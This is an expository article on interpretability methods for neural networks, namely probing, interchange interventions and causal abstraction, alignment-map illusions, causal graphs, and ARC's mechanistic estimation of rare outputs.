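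They also applied it to a network that flags households in a US food-assistance programme for review, using a causal model based on the programme's regulations. The median number of causes per decision was 23. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. In synthetic tests, 74.3% of the causes found under independence did change the prediction but included more inputs than necessary, so redundancy was a more common problem than error. Written regulations are a good basis for a causal model because they state how some quantities follow from others, but most datasets come without such rules. Even a median of 23 separate causes would be hard for a caseworker to use.

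## Deciding whether a learned representation explains the data

Someone who concludes that a diagnostic network "has learned about infection" could mean any of three things:

1. An observer can work out from the network's activations whether the patient has an infection.
2. The network uses this information to make its predictions.
3. Infection is a real cause of the patient's symptoms, and the links that the network relies on match the causal links in patients.

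Each claim needs its own evidence. Decoding the activations can show that the information is present. Showing that the network uses it requires changing the activations and observing what happens to the output. The last claim is about patients, so it needs evidence of what happens when something changes in patients or their surroundings.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives related criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A feature whose meaning is "whatever activates it" fails the last criterion, because no activation could count as an error.

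### What decoding shows

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. The linear regressions that recovered belief states from transformers were probes. A probe's success depends on its own power as well as on the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover any property of the input from a network that has learned nothing.

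Researchers proposed several remedies, such as checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or measuring how long a description of the probe has to be. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

Even the simplest probe can find information that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a copy of an English language model with one extra neuron. The neuron's activation is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender from it perfectly, but deleting the neuron would never change the model's output.

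### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by comparing the network with an *algorithm*, a small causal model with named intermediate variables. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on a base input and a source input, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and compute the rest of the base run. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. If the two outputs agree for every swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, and the copied activations correspond to the algorithm's variable.

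A simplified version of Geiger and colleagues' example has four binary inputs in two pairs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second does. It then checks whether B₁ = B₂. The network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

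$$y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|,$$

and answers "yes" when y = 0.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Source input (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base input with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0 while B₂ stays at 0, so the answer also becomes "yes". The units h₁ and h₂ together pass this test for every pair of inputs. h₁ alone fails it, because copying only h₁ from this source changes nothing, so the network still answers "no".

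This is a *constructive* abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units. Trained networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers first apply an invertible function φ, the *alignment map*. They swap some of the new coordinates and then apply the inverse:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h^{\text{source}}),\; \phi_{\text{rest}}(h^{\text{base}})\big),$$

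where S is the set of swapped coordinates. *Distributed alignment search* trains φ to make the swapped network give the algorithm's answers. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of held-out swaps for which it does. In a network trained on a richer version of the matching task, a search for separate groups of units failed, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

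More than one account can match the same network. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a model with only two nodes, input and output, is a causal abstraction of any network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* says that even for a fixed network and algorithm, the alignment map is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

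Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the map supplies a missing variable. A circuit computes whether the first pair of inputs matches (B₁) and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never computes whether the second pair matches (B₂). But B₂ is true exactly when the two computed results are equal, so an invertible map can produce it from them. To imitate setting B₁, one then has to replace part of the circuit's computation instead of just changing a value.

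### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that if φ can be any invertible function, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
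- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The layers have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, including values that arise after earlier swaps. The idea behind it is that φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation vector, so φ can give it any code, such as the algorithm's variables in some coordinates and an identifying number in the others. A swap usually creates a combination of codes that no input has, and the inverse map can send that combination to whichever activation vector produces the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map performs the last step of the algorithm, and the network only converts the result into an output.

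Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In a small network for the matching task, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The most flexible maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm.

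The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The theorem covers only models that solve the task, so the experiments with untrained models go beyond it.

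An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the training of the largest model, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear representations, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

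### Prediction as a stricter test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map, however contrived, lets a person control it in the algorithm's terms. They argue that a good explanation must do more, because people usually want to know how a system will handle new inputs or behave after further training. If a child compares pairs of faces by checking each pair for a match, the same method should work for pairs of arrows, but a contrived map gives no reason to expect it to carry over.

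Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A map trained on texts with one set of people's names failed on texts with different names. But their maps generalised to new inputs of the kind they had been trained on, so an ordinary held-out set is too weak a test. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in another currency.

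Another response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have such representations. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, but with a more flexible map, the researcher no longer knows how much of the match comes from the map.

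### How linear maps can mislead

Sutter and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can also produce a false match. A *parasite feature* joins two causally unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output.

In a toy version of the model with the extra neuron, let g be the value of the gender neuron and let n control the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. "The man" and "the woman" both give n = −1, but their values of g differ by 2.

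- A rotation with one swapped coordinate must read and change the activations along the same direction. In the best case it raises n by 1, to the boundary at 0.
- A more general linear map can read the difference in g and add any multiple of it to n, so it can raise n to 1.

Swapping in the value from "the woman" then makes the model continue "the man" with "are" instead of "is". Someone who saw only the swap would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

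Sutter and colleagues found this false rule in the language model Pythia-1B. Their maps combined a rotation with a linear change to only two coordinates. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can find parasite features.

A more plausible case came from two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that models compute whether to carry a one, but searches using rotations had not located this variable. The slightly more flexible maps located it, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as it would in the proposed algorithm. Yet removing the variable's two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore seems to rely very little on these dimensions for addition, although language models can sometimes compensate for missing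 parts.

The geometry was another sign that the learned feature was not real. The inputs separated along one direction and the outputs along a perpendicular one. For a real feature, whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases discredit the method. Makelov and colleagues had described similar illusions that use directions with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can lie partly along such directions, so using them doesn't by itself make an intervention unfaithful. This reply doesn't fully address parasite features, which can occur without such directions. A practical control is to search for an algorithm that the model plainly doesn't follow, such as the gender rule. If that search succeeds, finding a plausible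 algorithm in the same way is weak evidence that the model follows it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask an explanation to do more than match a network's outputs. They call it *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. They also distinguish explaining a network from explaining the subject of its task. A network could pass every test of whether it uses a variable even if that variable doesn't exist in the world, as reasoning shortcuts show.

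### Several graphs for one distribution

Evidence about the world is necessary because different causal graphs can produce the same data. In *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, a family archive records whether it rained each day, whether the sprinkler was on, and whether the sidewalk was wet and slippery. A textbook procedure builds a minimal I-map from this record by adding the variables in a chosen order and giving each one only the parents it needs from the variables already added.

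| Order | Arrows | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery | Rain → wet, sprinkler → wet, wet → slippery | 8 |
| Wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain | Wet → sprinkler, wet → slippery, wet → rain, sprinkler → rain | 9 |

The second graph reverses two arrows and adds a spurious one from the sprinkler to rain. The extra arrow is necessary because of explaining away. Suppose it rains on a quarter of days and the sprinkler is on, independently, one day in seven. The sidewalk is wet with probability 0.98 after both, 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone and 0.01 after neither. On a day with a wet sidewalk, the probability of rain is 0.97 if the sprinkler was off and 0.29 if it was on.

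Both graphs represent the same joint distribution, so they give the same answer to every question about the record. They give different answers about what would happen if someone kept the sidewalk dry with a tarp. In the first graph, the probability of rain stays at 0.25. In the second, it falls to 0.03, as if the tarp could prevent rain. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* uses this difference to define a causal network, in which each variable must have the same probability given its parents whether someone observes the parents' values or sets them.

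A network that perfectly fits recorded data on rain and wet sidewalks could have hidden units arranged like either causal graph, with rain causing the wet sidewalk or the wet sidewalk causing rain. Swapping the units' activations between inputs could confirm that the network uses them. Neither result would show which graph is correct, but covering the sidewalk with a tarp to keep it dry and checking whether it still rains as often would.

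A shift in conditions can also provide evidence. If a wetter season raises the chance of rain to one half, only one of the eight probabilities in the first graph changes, while seven of the nine in the second graph change, one of them only slightly. Data from both seasons therefore give a reason to prefer the first graph, provided that the season affects only the rain.

### The more compact graph

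One reply to the sprinkler example is that the record already favours the causal graph, because it needs eight probabilities and the second graph needs nine. With n days of data, an unnecessary probability lengthens the description by about ½ log₂ n bits, which is 8.5 bits for 140,000 days. Removing the arrow from the sprinkler to rain in the second graph would lengthen it far more, because the graph would then imply a false independence that adds 0.13 bits a day, or about 18,000 bits over the whole record. A search for the shortest description would therefore choose the causal graph.

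The objection to this reply uses the same table with the variables renamed. "Wet" now stands for camping, "sprinkler" for swimming, "slippery" for eating s'mores and "rain" for being tired. The graph with nine probabilities now looks right, because camping leads to swimming and both make people tired, while the compact graph implies that being tired and swimming cause camping.

Defenders of compactness answer that the camping story is an unlikely source of this table, because "swimming" and "tired" are independent in it. If swimming made people tired and camping led to both, the two could be independent only if the influences cancelled exactly, which would violate faithfulness. Compactness is therefore good evidence of causal direction where exact cancellation is improbable. It is weaker evidence for systems that some process has tuned. For example, a good thermostat keeps the indoor temperature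 almost constant, so the temperature hardly correlates with the heating that controls it.

Effects that nearly cancel can also mislead. Suppose camping leads to swimming, but a family spends every 4 July at a campsite without a lake. The date then correlates with camping but hardly with swimming, which wrongly suggests that swimming causes camping. Compactness also gives no basis for choosing between infection → fever and fever → infection, since both need three probabilities.

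### Would an explicit graph explain more?

John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that models with explicit graphs are no easier to interpret than neural networks. He says the sprinkler graph looks clear because of labels such as "rain", which the mathematics doesn't use. The same graph could describe how the season affects someone's sleep through room temperature and exercise. If the labels were random strings, connecting a node to something in the world would be no easier than connecting a neuron. Labels can even be harmful, because people may assume without checking that a node called "tree" represents trees.

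A comment on the post objects that a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, and that probabilistic models often need fewer parameters for the same problem. The difference matters less between models with a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could read that many.

A Bayes net (a dependency graph with its probabilities) usually comes with a known inference procedure, which combines local factors in a prescribed way. The reader then knows what kind of computation produces the output, even if the nodes have no names. Discovering that a neural network performs Bayesian inference on some large graph would be major progress in interpretability, whereas we already know this about an explicit Bayes net. If we ignore the inference procedures, though, a Bayes net and a neural network are both circuits with local connections.

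This objection is partly right. An unlabelled sprinkler graph still implies that two of its nodes are independent, and anyone with the data can check that. If the graph is causal, it also predicts that setting the third node leaves those two unchanged. Wentworth's argument is stronger for learned graphs with millions of nodes, where exact inference is often infeasible. If a neural network approximates the inference, the system again contains a computation that nobody understands.

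Beren Millidge's 2025 essay against sparse graph learning raises the practical question of whether such a graph could be learned at all. A few concepts may explain most of a scene, he argues, but a long tail of detail remains, so a small graph would limit accuracy. He then tries to design a method for learning the larger graph and arrives at an ordinary neural network:

1. The function at each node could be anything, so the designer replaces it with an adjustable approximator.
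2. Choosing which nodes to connect is a discrete problem and hard to optimise at scale. The designer connects all of them and learns the strength of each connection.
3. Full Bayesian inference over the parameters is too expensive. Keeping only one best setting reduces the objective to the usual cross-entropy loss.

Graphics processors also encourage the use of densely connected networks, because they handle dense matrices efficiently and gain little from irregular patterns of missing connections. Millidge acknowledges that better algorithms or hardware could change this.

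His argument is about what people can train, and it doesn't make the trained network easier to interpret. The second step adds the connections missing from the graph, which removes all the independences that their absence represented. Even if a dense network behaves approximately like a sparse causal graph, its connections may not show which graph. The argument applies mainly when the graph is unknown, because a known graph can be built into the network as a mask.

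### Explanations that people need not read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not require that people understand the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a formal account of a network's structure that may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm uses this account to estimate the network's average output over some distribution of inputs.

The motivating problem is to estimate how often a model produces a catastrophic output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure it, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

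The shortcut of multiplying the three probabilities relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². The explanation must therefore use the structure of the network and its inputs to show that the conditions are independent.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that, for every architecture, a suitable estimator G exists and that every network has a short enough explanation π for it. G may run for about as long as evaluating the network on 1/ε² samples takes. Its error must satisfy

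$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

Here θ contains the network's weights, M is its output, and c and x are two parts of a random input. The right-hand side is the average squared error of estimating by random sampling. We include c because if the estimator had to answer only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The explanation can't list the answers for every c, because its length may grow only in proportion to the number of weights.

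The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, which ARC describes informally as deducing the average from the network's structure. For example, suppose the structure suggests an average of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust for only those 100 inputs and estimate 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, unless the explanation gave a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

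A simple mechanistic estimate passes means from layer to layer, as in the forward pass of a belief network. A better explanation would include the correlations that this loses. In another of ARC's examples, the explanation is that only the first ten of 100 input bits affect the output, so the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten.

ARC also hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training itself. It has reported progress on some random mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of a region defined by random linear constraints. Success on large trained networks would help predict what they do, but it would not show that their variables correspond to causes of the data, because a network with the causal links reversed could have an equally good explanation.

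### Claims, tests and mistakes

| Claim | Test | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about a variable | Train a simple probe, test it on new inputs, and compare it with probes of an untrained network | Assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can find |
| The network uses the variable | Swap activations on unfamiliar kinds of input, remove the relevant directions, and try to match an algorithm known to be false | Crediting the network with work that the alignment map does |
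| The variable and its links exist in the data's causes | Change the variable in the world, or compare settings in which a known part of the process differs | Inferring causal direction from a good fit to one distribution |
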